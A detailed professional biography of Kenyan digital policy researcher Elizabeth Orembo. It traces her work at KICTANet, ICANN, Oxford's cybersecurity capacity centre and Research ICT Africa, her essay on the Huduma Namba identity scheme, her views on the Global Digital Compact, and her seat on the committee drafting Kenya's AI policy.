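# Elizabeth Orembo: a professional biography of the Kenyan digital policy researcher

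## Education and early work at KICTANet

Elizabeth Orembo, who usually signs as Liz, is a Kenyan researcher on internet, data and AI policy. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's short profile *Elizabeth Orembo*, she leads international and regional engagement at Research ICT Africa, a digital policy think tank in Cape Town, and sits on the board of the Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet). Her documented career begins at KICTANet.

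She holds a bachelor's degree in communications from the University of Nairobi. The only source for this is *Liz Orembo* on ICANNWiki, a wiki about the people around the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's domain name system. The entry gives no year for the degree and lists no later degree. Neither the Böll profile nor Research ICT Africa's staff biography, *Liz Orembo*, covers her education.

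### KICTANet and her posts there

KICTANet is a think tank and discussion network on technology policy. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) set it up in 2003 under a project to widen access to information and communications technology (ICT) in Africa. Its members come from civil society, industry, the technical community, universities, the media and government, and they hold much of their discussion on a mailing list. KICTANet divides its work into policy advocacy, capacity building, research and stakeholder engagement.

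This mixed membership is usually called "multistakeholder". In multistakeholder policy-making, companies, engineers and civil society groups take part alongside governments, whereas only governments have a seat in treaty talks. The best-known venue is the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting that the United Nations convenes. The IGF takes no binding decisions, but it is useful because it brings together people who run networks, regulate them and campaign about them. Many countries hold their own version. KICTANet has convened Kenya's since 2008, according to Kenya IGF's *KeSIG Programs*. In her report on the 2017 forum, June Okal thanked Orembo as one of KICTANet's steering team. She now chairs the forum's advisory committee.

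Orembo was a fellow, an associate and a trustee at KICTANet, probably in that order, though no source dates the changes. ICANNWiki lists her as both a fellow and an associate in an entry whose latest datable event is from November 2016. GenderIT, a feminist site on internet policy that published an essay of hers in May 2019, lists her as an associate. She gave her position as trustee in her ICANN statement of interest, a form on which participants disclose their affiliations. The form is undated, but it lists a committee seat for 2019-2020, so she cannot have completed it before 2019. On it she described her work at KICTANet as research, policy advocacy, communications and programme management. Trustees ordinarily oversee an organisation and leave others to run it, but Orembo seems to have helped with both.

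According to ICANNWiki, she worked as a fellow on internet freedoms (freedom of expression, access to information and privacy) and trained journalists in digital security. In her own statement, she says she also coordinated digital safety and literacy training for women activists and politicians. Neither source gives dates or attendance figures for this work.

In October 2016, KICTANet invited applications for the first Kenya School of Internet Governance and named Orembo as the project's coordinator (Mutung'u, 2016, *Kenya School of Internet Governance*). The course ran at Strathmore University in Nairobi from 16 to 18 November, with funding from Facebook and the East African office of Hivos, a development organisation. It was meant for officials, academics, technical people, activists, bloggers and journalists who were new to internet governance. It covered the main issues, Kenya's laws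 and policies, and how to be heard in the bodies that make them.

KICTANet started the Kenya School of Internet Governance because the 2015 Kenya IGF had drawn many young people and professionals who, according to APC, lacked the background to join the discussion. A review of national ICT policy led by KICTANet had met the same difficulty. To help such people take part, the first school included practical sessions on how to submit comments on a policy. Fifty people attended. Orembo was among the guests and trainers at the second edition. KICTANet's note of thanks, *2nd Edition of Kenya School of Internet Governance*, gives the number of participants as 45 and names other people as the organising team. The Kenya IGF counts 350 people trained between 2016 and 2022 and describes the school as the first national one of its kind in Africa. APC announced the eleventh edition in 2026, by which time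 the school was a self-paced online course. APC also reported that the first graduates were contributing usefully to policy, but this was KICTANet's assessment of its own programme, and the attendance figures do not show whether it is right.

### Her path through ICANN

Orembo entered ICANN through NextGen@ICANN, a programme that brings university students from the surrounding region to an ICANN meeting and guides them through it. In December 2015, ICANN named her among 30 people chosen from 85 applicants for its 55th meeting, in Marrakesh in March 2016. Six of the 30 were Kenyans. The programme's focus on undergraduate and graduate students suggests that she was still studying or had recently stopped, though the rules may have been looser in practice. Férdeline (2016), in *NextGen at ICANN Application Round Opens for ICANN57*, told a mailing list of non-commercial users that anyone in the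 host region aged 30 or under and interested in the field should apply, and that ICANN would pay for travel.

She then returned as a NextGen ambassador, a former participant who guides the next group, though the sources disagree about when. ICANNWiki lists her as an ambassador at the 57th meeting, held in Hyderabad in November 2016. Orembo writes "ICANN 2017 NextGen Ambassador" in her statement and adds that she mentored five participants. ICANN (2016) reported five ambassadors for Hyderabad without naming them. She is not among the five that ICANN (2016) named for the Copenhagen meeting in March 2017, or the five that ICANN named for its 59th meeting in June 2017. If her date is right, she must have served at the 60th meeting, the last of that year. Otherwise ICANNWiki is right and she wrote the wrong year, which would not be surprising in a form she completed some time afterwards.

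From 2017 to 2018, again by her own account, she sat on the committee that selects NextGen participants, which she joined within about two years of her own selection. Its members are volunteers from ICANN's community, along with business people, staff and former participants, and they assess applicants on their studies and their interest in internet policy.

Her other roles were closer to policymaking. ICANN develops policy for generic domain endings, such as .com, through the Generic Names Supporting Organization, whose working groups draft recommendations. One of these groups was reviewing the protections that ICANN had created for trademark owners when it opened the way to hundreds of new endings in 2012. According to ICANN's *Early Engagement Policy Documents* (2017), the review covered the Trademark Clearinghouse, a central database of verified marks, and two services that depend on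 it. "Sunrise" gives trademark owners a first chance to register matching names under a new ending. "Trademark claims" warns anyone else who tries to register such a name. The group was also to examine a fast procedure for suspending domains that plainly infringe a mark. Each of these protections disadvantages non-commercial users, since a trademark is often an ordinary word or surname to which other people have a fair claim. ICANNWiki describes Orembo simply as part of the group, but by her own account she was an observer, which in such groups means following the work without taking part in its decisions.

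Orembo also says she sat on the policy committee of the Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group in 2019-2020. The group represents civil society, academic and individual users within the Generic Names Supporting Organization. Its policy committee develops the group's positions and advises the councillors who vote for it. ICANN's membership page for the committee has places for six councillors and two appointees from each of the group's two constituencies. Orembo belonged to the Non-Commercial Users Constituency and presumably held one of its two places, but an early version of the page leaves both blank. The evidence for her seat is therefore her own statement, as it is for her place on the selection committee.

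### Research on the state of the internet in Kenya

According to Orembo's statement, she was the lead researcher of a KICTANet report on Kenyan ICT in 2017. The draft lists no author, but she sent it to the mailing list on 23 March 2018, the day KICTANet was due to hold an event reviewing the year (Orembo (2018), in *Draft Report*). The draft's opinions are best attributed to KICTANet.

KICTANet's *State of ICT Report 2017* (2018) grew out of a "wishlist" exercise in December 2015, in which people in the sector listed what they wanted government and others to work on, according to KICTANet's introduction to the report, *The Internet*. The researchers turned the wishes into 23 questions on policy, access, infrastructure and skills, which 52 people from business, universities, civil society and government answered. A third of the respondents were women. The report therefore records the views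 of 52 insiders, who cannot represent the country's internet users.

Respondents had a rather poor opinion of the government. Some 46% judged that it had opened ICT policy to public participation to a moderate extent, up from 41% the year before, but 77% rated the sector's record on opportunities for women, young people, people with disabilities and marginalised groups as poor or moderate. More than half knew of no policy for bringing ICT to the counties. Ministries carried out the public consultation that the constitution required, but stakeholders complained that documents came late, deadlines were short and nobody told them what had happened to their comments. According to the draft, two government websites, eCitizen and the tax portal iTax, also offered critical services without accessibility features for users with disabilities.

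According to the draft, about 80% of the issues respondents raised as priorities for the coming year concerned security in a broad sense, with data protection alone at 20%, though the smaller figures printed beside the 80% do not add up to anything near it. Respondents asked for a legal framework to protect personal data, which Kenya did not yet have, and wanted the internet treated as a public good. KICTANet recommended wider inclusion in policy-making, more openness from the authorities and action against monopolies, while favouring partnerships between the state and private companies. One respondent objected to looking to technology for answers: "Tech is a tool not the solution."

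Orembo was then assistant researcher on a second national study, the Kenyan pilot of UNESCO's indicators for judging whether a country's internet respects rights, is open, is accessible to all and has multistakeholder governance. KICTANet told its mailing list that the full set has 303 indicators, of which 109 are core. The draft report, KICTANet's *Assessing Internet Development in Kenya* (2020), covers the core indicators and dates the work's completion to March 2020. The version UNESCO published under the same title in 2020 runs to 167 pages and warns that the core indicators cannot capture every aspect of digital life in the country.

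### The Huduma Namba essay

Between the two studies, Orembo published the most substantial signed text of her KICTANet years. *What lies behind the fears of digital identity* (2019) appeared on GenderIT, and a later listing gives its date as 30 May. It is about Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number", a single identity number for which Kenya had begun mass registration that spring. Officials first collected people's details, including biometric data such as fingerprints, and were to issue an electronic card afterwards. The number would let the government search one database for a person's health insurance, tax and other records.

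The essay follows Nyangi, an 18-year-old woman whom registration officers turn away because she has no papers. Her late mother gave birth to her at home and never obtained a birth certificate. Without the number, Nyangi could lose access to government aid and college admission. She will also struggle later to get the ordinary identity card, without which young people risk police harassment. Orembo does not say whether Nyangi is a real person or an illustration, and Nyangi's disillusion is sometimes hard to distinguish from Orembo's own. The case still shows how the scheme, which was meant to give people an identity, excluded those who needed it most by requiring them to prove their identity first.

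Orembo grants early on that the number could help someone like Nyangi. Her home area, Kano, floods every year and people lose their documents, whereas fingerprints cannot wash away. But the government had announced that citizens would still need the old identity card alongside the new one. Orembo asks why it should not build on the existing identity number, since people had already provided all the information on the form at one time or another. The project was to cost 6 billion shillings, about 59 million US dollars, in a country worried about its debts.

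Orembo also objects in the piece to the registration deadline. The government gave people about a month to register and warned that it would refuse services to those without a number. She compares this to a state issuing birth certificates only to babies whose parents applied within six weeks, and asks whether the other babies would stop being Kenyan. In her view, a register of citizens should have no closing date, because people do not lose their citizenship by missing a deadline.

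In the GenderIT text, Orembo complains that officials took data protection to mean only a secure database. Securing a database against outsiders does not settle which officials may look at a record, for what purpose, or who hears complaints from people those officials have wronged. The Senate and the ICT ministry were each preparing a data protection proposal, but registration went ahead before either became law. Orembo writes that the government replied to objectors, "If you are a law-abiding citizen, what are you hiding?"

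Orembo argues that in Kenya a surname often reveals a person's ethnic community, and elections divide along ethnic lines. Someone with access to the database could delete the records of people called Wafula or Nekesa, who could then not obtain the identity card they need to vote. She says a central register makes this easy, though she does not allege that anyone had done it or planned to. She asks for rules on who may see which data, and for frequent audits open to the public. She adds that the government had first presented the scheme as a way to trace terrorists and their networks, after a terrorist attack in Nairobi early that year. After earlier attacks, she says, the authorities had ransacked the homes of particular communities.

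A general distrust of official technology underlies all this. Kenya had introduced technology into its elections, but the results were still disputed. It had bought a financial management system to stop corruption in public contracts, but the press kept reporting enormous losses. eCitizen had made services quicker, but passport applicants still queued all day to give their fingerprints. A respondent to the 2017 survey had singled out the financial system and eCitizen as dishonestly run, so Orembo was voicing a suspicion that already existed in her circle.

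Even so, she calls Huduma Namba a good idea that is poorly implemented. She writes that Kenya has "a very big identification crisis", in which communities have inflated their census numbers to gain resources, some people have voted more than once using duplicate cards, and many in rural areas have no card. The essay may not support her mild verdict on the scheme. She maintains in her last paragraph that digital identification cannot work amid corruption, inequality and mistrust. If so, better implementation would not be enough, and those conditions would have to change first.

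Grace Mutung'u's August 2021 article, *Kenya*, reports the government's argument that a single trusted number would let people identify themselves online and open a new era in public services, then compares it with what happened. Officials counted about 36 million people registered in May 2019. Orembo's essay gives a much lower figure of 23 million, out of a population of 50 million, but she seems to have written it while registration was still under way. Demand for the cards was weaker, with only about 300,000 responses from the more than 2.2 million people the government texted about them. Mutung'u also finds that people without documents come disproportionately from already marginalised communities, such as those along the borders, which supports the worry about Nyangi. Mutung'u is a KICTANet colleague of Orembo's and so not a wholly independent source, but the figures on registrations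 and cards come from the government.

On 1 April 2019, before Orembo's essay appeared, the High Court heard a challenge from the Nubian Rights Forum and other groups. It let registration proceed but barred the government, for the time being, from making it compulsory, setting a deadline or refusing services to the unregistered. Orembo's account of queues and threats suggests that the order changed little in practice. In November 2019 Kenya passed its Data Protection Act, which created a data commissioner, gave people rights over their personal data and required an impact assessment before any processing likely to put those rights at high risk. In its full judgment in January 2020, the High Court struck down the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates and allowed the rest of the scheme to continue only under a comprehensive regulatory framework. The judges accepted that the scheme might exclude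 people without papers and wanted rules to address this, but did not think the risk was enough to void the scheme. In October 2021 the same court quashed the rollout of the cards because the government had not done the impact assessment that the Act required, and ordered it to do one before rolling out the cards.

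## From Oxford to Research ICT Africa and the Global Digital Compact

By the end of 2021, Orembo was communications and engagement officer at the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), which studies what helps countries protect their networks and the people who use them. She remained a KICTANet trustee. According to her undated GCSCC staff page, she also helped organise the Kenyan and East African IGFs and served as a rapporteur at the African IGF.

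### The Oxford post

The centre's main tool is the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, which assesses a country in five areas. Digital Watch's *Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre* lists these as policy and strategy, responsible online behaviour across society, knowledge and skills, law and regulation, and the control of risk through technology and procedures. Each area divides into factors, and each factor into aspects. In the 2016 edition, for example, the first factor under policy and strategy was the national cybersecurity strategy, and its aspects were the strategy's development, organisation and content. In slides from March 2021, GCSCC counted 23 factors, almost 800 indicators and five stages of maturity.

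A country may have good laws but hardly anyone trained to apply them, so a government can learn more from separate results for each area than from one overall score. According to the University of Oxford's *Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre*, governments can use the model to assess themselves, compare their position with a benchmark and decide where to invest. Self-assessment does mean that a government is judging its own work. The university adds that better security policy should respect privacy and freedom of expression, both of which Orembo had worked on as a KICTANet fellow.

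Orembo handled the centre's communications and external relations. She organised meetings and events, kept staff and partners in touch, and worked closely with the Cybersecurity Capacity Centre for Southern Africa (C3SA) at the University of Cape Town. The Oxford centre named C3SA as one of two regional partners in its *CMM Edition Launch Press Release* (2021), which announced a revised version of the model. In the same year, C3SA applied the model to all sixteen countries of the Southern African Development Community in its *Southern African Development Community Cybersecurity Maturity Report 2021*, though no source connects Orembo with that study.

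According to Research ICT Africa's announcement of her appointment, she worked with governments and cybersecurity specialists to carry out national assessments in different regions, though it names no country. This is a larger role than the one described on the Oxford centre's page, which does not list assessments among her duties. She may have arranged the reviews and brought in the right people while others did the grading.

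The start and end dates of Orembo's Oxford post are not public. The best evidence for when she held it is a magazine list, *35 MOST INFLUENTIAL WOMEN IN TECH*, in which Odero calls her the "current" communications and engagement officer. Other entries on the list mention events of December 2021. Odero's description of the job repeats the Oxford staff page almost word for word, so it adds nothing about what Orembo did there.

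This list has 35 names, in no particular order, and Orembo's is the thirty-fourth. PC Tech Magazine's *NITA-U Female ICT Experts Recognized Among Africa’s Most Influential Women in Tech* also gives the number as 35 and includes her. Research ICT Africa's announcement gets the number wrong, saying that CIO East Africa, a technology magazine, named her among the 100 most influential women in technology in 2021. The figure of 100 may come from Odero's entry, which mentions that Orembo was "nominated among the 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics, 2021". That is a separate annual list by the group Women in AI Ethics, as CHAI's *Caroline Jeanmaire Recognized in 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics List* (2020) explains. Odero's wording does not make clear whether Orembo made the final list or was only nominated.

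### The 2022 study of political disinformation

In June 2022, two months before Kenya's general election, KICTANet and CIPESA, a digital rights organisation in Kampala, published Wamunyu and Okal's (2022) *Disinformation Actors, Legislation, Pathways and Responses in Kenya’s Political Sphere*. The study credits Orembo and Grace Githaiga with reviewing and editing the text. Orembo later worked on the same subject.

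Wamunyu and Okal read laws, company policies and selected social media posts. They also interviewed nine people, including journalists, politicians, lawyers and fact-checkers, and held a group discussion with analysts who monitor the media for a regulator. This evidence is enough to describe how people produce disinformation in Kenya, but not to show how much of it voters saw.

They found that politicians pay "influencers" to promote them or malign their opponents. Wamunyu and Okal, citing a 2021 Mozilla Foundation report, put the pay at about 10 to 15 US dollars a day for taking part in three campaigns. Some people rent out their verified accounts. Hired users pose as ordinary citizens to make a candidate look popular, a tactic known as astroturfing. Groups also gang up on someone with a different opinion until other readers begin to doubt that opinion. One interviewee, who ran the accounts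 of two politicians, said that at a politician's request he had promoted the politician's false claim about building a road, which was the national government's job.

Most of this needed little skill, since anyone with a phone can crop or relabel a photograph. More elaborate fakes had also appeared, including a September 2020 video that showed Raila Odinga, a presidential candidate, watching his rival William Ruto sing a gospel song that Ruto never sang. In areas with fewer internet users, campaigns relied on radio, leaflets and posters.

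The study is rather critical of the state's response. Under the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018, anyone who knowingly publishes false information that causes panic or violence, or is likely to damage a reputation, faces up to ten years in prison. Police had arrested bloggers and activists under the Act, but two interviewees said the state could not obtain convictions. Wamunyu and Okal suspect that the authorities were using the law to silence dissent, but a journalist they interviewed thought it at least made people answer for spreading falsehoods. Wamunyu and Okal would rather see platforms behave better, the public get help recognising false content, and public bodies release information promptly.

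### Research ICT Africa and her first work there

Orembo joined Research ICT Africa (RIA) as a research fellow between the end of 2021 and January 2023, the date of the first publication that lists her under that title. By then, RIA had spent about two decades collecting evidence on how Africans use digital technology and how governments could spread its benefits more equally. Much of this evidence comes from its After Access surveys, including those of 2018 and 2022. RIA also helped draft the African Union's Data Policy Framework, which the Union finalised in 2022. Its donors have included Canada's International Development Research Centre, the Swedish and German development agencies and the Gates Foundation.

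In January 2023, Orembo and two RIA colleagues published *Information Disorders in Africa*, an annotated bibliography (Timcke, Orembo and Hlomani, 2023). It summarises academic articles on the internet and public life, mainly in Kenya, South Africa and Zimbabwe. They worked on it as part of a research project on the Global South led by Herman Wasserman of Stellenbosch University, who had found that Northern examples and models dominated the field. In the introduction, they acknowledge that the bibliography has its own bias. It covers only work in English, and the three countries receive most attention partly because their scholars have better links to international journals.

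Timcke alone signed the introduction, which uses "information disorder" in an unusual sense. Wamunyu and Okal had sorted content by truth and intent: misinformation is false or imprecise and may be innocent, disinformation is deliberately false, and malinformation uses real facts to do harm. Timcke defines information disorder by its political effect, as a process in which reactionary forces use new media to stall democratic change. Under this definition a government can be the chief offender, as in the bibliography's example of South Africa under President Thabo Mbeki, whose government spread AIDS denialism while the Treatment Action Campaign fought for access to medicine.

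In April 2023 the same three researchers and Theresa Schültken followed this with a report, *The Materials of Misinformation on the African Continent* (Timcke, Orembo et al., 2023). It covers the business of election interference, recommendation systems, deceptive design and artificial intelligence. The researchers also ask whether fighting misinformation can have harmful side effects, a natural question after the Kenyan arrests.

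The online publication Tech Policy Press has a contributor page for Orembo that lists her research subjects as information integrity, AI governance and data policy, but it lists no articles by her. Her known signed work on these subjects up to mid-2025 therefore consists of the two joint publications and a short text, mostly about the Global Digital Compact, on RIA's website from March 2025.

### RIA's submission to the Global Digital Compact

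UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI, in September 2024. Secretary-General António Guterres had earlier asked governments, companies and civil society for their views. Research ICT Africa published a discussion paper, took comments by email and through its website, held a webinar and then revised the paper into a submission. The submission is undated but cites a figure for 2023.

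Research ICT Africa (RIA) lists fifteen people who prepared the submission, including Orembo, and names her and Alison Gillwald, its executive director, as the two contacts. The arguments are joint work, and RIA does not credit individuals with particular sections. Orembo's listing as a contact suggests that she was helping to manage RIA's part in the process.

The submission centres on what RIA calls the "digital inequality paradox", in which inequality grows as more people connect. When a network carries only calls and texts, the main divide is between people who have a phone and people who do not. The internet adds divisions among its users. Some can afford only a small amount of slow data and use a few basic services, others use the internet to earn a living, and a small number create new products and profit from them. AI can widen these gaps further. People who are rarely online leave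 little data, so systems that learn from data represent them poorly, and automated decisions may discriminate against them.

The paradox, which RIA calls an empirical observation, depends on which inequality one measures. In its submission, RIA expects the gap between men and women in internet access to narrow slowly and unevenly as more people connect. The paradox must therefore concern what people gain from being online, which is harder to measure than access. For this reason, RIA asks for nationally representative surveys of individuals. To support public data of this kind, it proposes putting 1% of domain name registration fees worldwide into a "digital solidarity fund". Orembo knew the domain name business from ICANN, but there is no evidence that the idea was hers.

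RIA faults both companies and states for how they handle disinformation. Platforms respond slowly to emergencies, have too few staff for the continent and have not invested in moderating African languages. Governments have shut down the internet or created vague "false news" offences, much as Wamunyu and Okal found in Kenya. RIA expects such laws to work even less well as AI produces more false content. It does not trust automated moderation either, because the companies keep their algorithms secret and use poorly treated workers to train them.

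RIA proposes a mixed system in which companies would still write their own content rules and moderate their own sites. Regulators would make them keep to their published terms and meet wider public standards. Civil society and other groups would help make and monitor the rules. Companies would also have to report on their moderation, give outsiders access to data and assess their effects on human rights. RIA wants them to spend more fairly on moderation in the Global South and to let auditors check that they do.

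The difficulty with this plan is the regulator, which RIA says must be structurally independent of politicians. A government willing to shut down the internet has little reason to create a body it cannot control. RIA's recommendations describe what a good regulator would do but give such a government no particular reason to want one.

The AI section begins with ownership. Foreign companies dominate the African market, and their systems, trained mainly on foreign data, may discriminate against local people or not suit them. African developers struggle to build alternatives because governments publish little data, and larger companies buy many local products. Africans also moderate content and prepare AI training data, but employers treat the work as unskilled and can easily replace anyone who complains.

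RIA also warns that AI-driven identity systems expose citizens to data breaches and to the sharing of their details with third parties, a concern similar to the one in Orembo's Huduma Namba essay. In the same submission, RIA asks for a complete ban on using biometric data to predict who will commit crimes, arguing that better technology could not make this practice just.

For AI generally, RIA wants governments to invest in connectivity and open data, teach people about AI at every level, and collect better data on women and other under-represented groups. It asks donors to pay for infrastructure while leaving African states free to decide their own AI rules. It also wants the few corporations that lead AI development to answer to public authorities for present and future risks. Few African regulators could enforce this accountability alone against a company on another continent, so a global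 agreement is a good place to seek it.

### The 2024 consultation and her view of the result

On 7 May 2024, RIA and the UN Economic Commission for Africa (ECA) held an online consultation on the GDC's "zero draft", the first text for negotiation. ECA (2024) reports that more than 100 people registered, but not how many attended. Orembo gave the opening presentation, on RIA's part in earlier consultations and its position on the draft. Moses Bayingana then introduced a draft African Digital Compact, which the African Union was preparing alongside the global one.

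Participants asked for new ways to fund affordable connections, including community-run networks, because about two-thirds of the region's population was still offline. They also wanted data broken down by sex and age, and a formal role for national and regional IGFs in following up the GDC. The next day, ECA's Mactar Seck presented the main messages at a workshop that ECA organised with the diplomats leading the negotiations, among others. ECA's account, written that May, could not show whether the messages changed the GDC's text.

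Orembo was disappointed with how the Global Digital Compact developed. *Reflections from the 2025 OGP Africa and Middle East Regional Meeting* (Orembo, 2025) describes robust early consultations and a first draft with strong human rights provisions, which later versions "progressively diluted". She writes that governments increasingly pushed aside evidence from civil society as they took over the process. She still finds significant commitments to a safe and secure internet in the final text.

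Gillwald had judged the GDC slightly more favourably soon after its adoption. Quoted in Research ICT Africa's *Harnessing global cooperation*, she regrets a "significant erosion" of principles of equity and redress, and of commitments to international funding beyond AI. But given the tensions between states, she thinks it "perhaps a triumph" that they agreed on anything. The two women differ mainly in that Orembo compares the GDC with its first draft, while Gillwald also considers the real possibility that there would have been no agreement. Both worked for an organisation that had campaigned for a stronger text, and neither quotes the drafts in her short statement to show what was lost.

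Orembo wrote her account after speaking on a panel on 24 March 2025 at a regional meeting of the Open Government Partnership, in which governments and civil society work to make government more open. She began her own contribution by arguing that "we cannot meaningfully discuss emerging technologies like AI" while deep inequalities in access persist. Her argument applies the digital inequality paradox to AI. She says After Access data show that disadvantaged people remain invisible in the data used to develop new technologies, which may then make existing inequalities worse.

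Her statement makes better sense as a warning against planning for AI as though the problem of access had been solved than as a literal call to postpone any discussion of AI until most Africans are properly online. Later in the same text, she encourages African civil society organisations to work with AI so that it serves social and civic purposes. She notes that they had already moved beyond advocacy to run community networks and build digital safety tools.

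Her second argument concerned the data governments hold. Governments provide most public services and collect large amounts of information about citizens in the process. As new technologies take over parts of this work, Orembo wants democratic principles to govern them, with stronger human rights, wider inclusion and greater civil and political freedom. She also wants governments and companies to give the public more access to data. RIA hosts the African Alliance for Access to Data, which brings together researchers, journalists and civil society groups to campaign for this access. The alliance grew out of a study of African researchers' demand for data held by international technology companies. It has helped the African Union Commission develop a resolution on using data for human development.

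Orembo's 2025 call for wider access to government data was a change of emphasis from 2019, when she worried that too many officials could look at Kenyans' identity records. The two positions are compatible if the state protects records about individuals and publishes statistics that identify nobody, but she does not make that distinction in the 2025 text. RIA had also warned in its submission that although open data is in theory available to everyone, powerful private interests can make the most use of it unless policy prevents this.

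Orembo also reports that other panellists wanted to prevent AI from causing harm or discrimination. She gives the example of a global agreement that would stop autonomous weapons from making life-and-death decisions without human intervention. Another concern raised in the discussion was that national and international talks on AI focus on economic development, leaving out some of the people affected and overlooking safety. She does not attribute these points to particular speakers or claim them as her own.

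The moderator asked how countries could put the GDC into practice. Orembo pointed to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN process of 2003 to 2005 that created the IGF. National and local groups then set up their own forums in countries such as Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria. She proposed that the GDC follow the same route, with the African Union preparing plans for the continent and multistakeholder meetings shaping both national and continental work. Participants in the May 2024 consultation had asked for much the same.

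The proposal suits Orembo's experience, since she had helped to run such forums for years. It would also give civil society a way back into a process that, in her view, governments had pushed it out of. National forums could help to decide what the GDC should mean in each country and could publicise a government's failure to act. But an IGF's conclusions are not binding, so the commitments would still depend on the governments that had weakened the text.

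## Kenya's AI policy and her present posts

By 2026 Orembo was helping to draft Kenya's first national policy on artificial intelligence while holding several other posts. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's undated profile of her has the fullest list of these posts. It mentions her seat on the drafting committee, which the government set up between November 2025 and January 2026, so the profile almost certainly dates from that period or later.

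### Her posts in 2026

The Böll profile lists her as RIA's International and Regional Engagement Lead, while her author biography on Tech Policy Press describes her as a research fellow who also leads international engagement. She may hold both titles, or the Tech Policy Press site may list an old one. She studies why African governments' digital plans succeed or fail, looking at institutions as well as technology.

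Her seat on KICTANet's board is probably the trusteeship she has held since at least 2019. Grace Githaiga is the organisation's chief executive and Ali Hussein Kassim is its chairman, so Orembo helps oversee KICTANet but does not manage it.

She also chairs the Africa Tech Policy Summit, which KICTANet organises to bring the continent's technology policies closer together. The first summit, in May 2025, had more than 600 participants, according to KICTANet's *Highlights*. The second took place in Nairobi from 19 to 21 May 2026, and CADE's *Africa Tech Policy Summit 2026 and 19th Kenya IGF* lists data, AI and regional policy alignment among its subjects. CIO Africa's *Kenya's Internet Governance Forum Signals A Continent Ready To Lead* (2026) confirms that Orembo chaired the second summit. No source names the chair of the first.

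The ICT ministry and the European Union supported the 2026 summit, as did Safaricom, Meta, TikTok and Huawei. Mercy Ndegwa, a public policy director at Meta, told participants that companies come partly to influence rules that affect their products, according to the news site Khusoko. That is a fair reason to attend, but it is also why the organisers should keep control of the agenda.

The Kenya IGF took up the last day of the summit. Orembo chairs its multistakeholder advisory committee, though no source gives the date of her appointment. Kenya IGF describes its youth committee as volunteers who prepare the programme, arrange logistics and bring in new participants, and the main committee presumably does similar work. The forum has grown from 60 participants to more than 300, but it cannot oblige anyone to act. At the end of the 2026 meeting, a ministry official, Alphonse Kanunga, promised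 that the government would consider the forum's resolutions when making policy and law.

Orembo is a member of the Advisory Network of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments, including Kenya's, that have pledged to support human rights on the internet. The network's members come from civil society, business and universities, and their advice to the governments is not binding. Two profiles list her membership, but neither gives a starting date.

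The Heinrich Böll Foundation adds that she has convened African participants on AI governance, WSIS and the GDC. She also takes part in UN work on cyber capacity, the field she worked in at Oxford, and in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN members agreed in the GDC to create the Global Dialogue, a forum that discusses AI policy but does not negotiate treaties. In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue*, the Global Center on AI Governance warned that a few powerful states and other actors could take most of AI's benefits. The foundation does not report what Orembo argued in any of these talks.

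The WSIS+20 review ended with a UN meeting in New York on 16 and 17 December 2025. The IGF's mandate, which the UN previously had to renew every few years, is now permanent. APC's *Statement to the UN General Assembly WSIS+20 High-Level Meeting* (2025) urged people to use the mandate "with creativity and courage, not complacency". Kenya is due to host the global IGF in December 2026, for the first time since 2011. Orembo's only known signed text since mid-2025, however, is about a Kenyan bill on AI.

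### From the strategy to a drafting committee

In March 2025, the ICT ministry launched a National AI Strategy for 2025 to 2030. The OECD's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026) describes the strategy's three main concerns as digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. The ministry consulted people through interviews, focus groups, town hall meetings and an online survey. The strategy sets goals and lists projects but does not impose legal duties on companies or public bodies.

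It does, however, set out how regulation should develop. According to *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, by CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University, the government planned to write a national policy and begin with soft regulation and "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. An AI Act would follow as the use of AI in Kenya matured.

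In June 2025, before the ministry officially began drafting the national AI policy, KICTANet signed an agreement to develop the policy jointly with MindHYVE.ai, a Californian AI company, and its partner DV8 Infosystems (Waweru, 2025, *Kenya Partners with US AI Firms to Co-Create National AI Policy*). The three planned a joint task team that would keep in touch with the government. Companies that sell AI systems have an interest in the rules for them, but there is no evidence that Orembo had any part in the agreement or that it carried over into the ministry's later work.

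The ministry opened its own process in November 2025 with a workshop in Nairobi, organised with KICTANet and UK International Development. Participants discussed ethics, data governance, innovation and regulation, according to TechAfrica News' *Kenya Launches Inception Workshop to Develop National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (2025). KICTANet became the lead implementing partner. Wilfred Omondi, an adviser at the British High Commission, told iAfrica that the British government's role was to finance the process and offer expertise where needed.

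A technical committee with members from universities, civil society, government, start-ups and international partners then took on the drafting. They planned to define the policy's scope, draft it, consult on it, complete it and prepare for its use. They hoped to have substantial drafts by March 2026 and a final policy by June. The Heinrich Böll Foundation lists Orembo as a member but does not say when she joined or which subjects she handles.

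The ministry held a national dialogue on AI on 9 March, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The committee missed its June target. On 30 June, the Cabinet created a Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence to coordinate policy across government, according to The Star's *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda* (2026). This is separate from the technical committee on which Orembo sits. CIPIT hopes the Cabinet committee will settle disputes between ministries over money and responsibilities.

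### The draft policy

Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy published the draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy in July 2026. Its *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging* (2026) credits a "multi-stakeholder committee" with developing the draft. No source attributes a particular provision to Orembo.

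*State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans' data* (Ogada, 2026) describes the main provisions on citizens' data. Anyone who develops or uses AI would have to follow the Data Protection Act when handling personal information. AI providers would have to keep data generated in Kenya subject to Kenyan law, and the government would invest in local data centres to reduce its dependence on foreign systems. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine, and could question an important automated decision, such as a loan refusal, or ask for a review.

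Under the draft policy, these safeguards would become enforceable only through a future AI Governance Act. Local data centres alone would also do little to stop Kenyan officials from misusing people's records, which was Orembo's main worry in her Huduma Namba essay.

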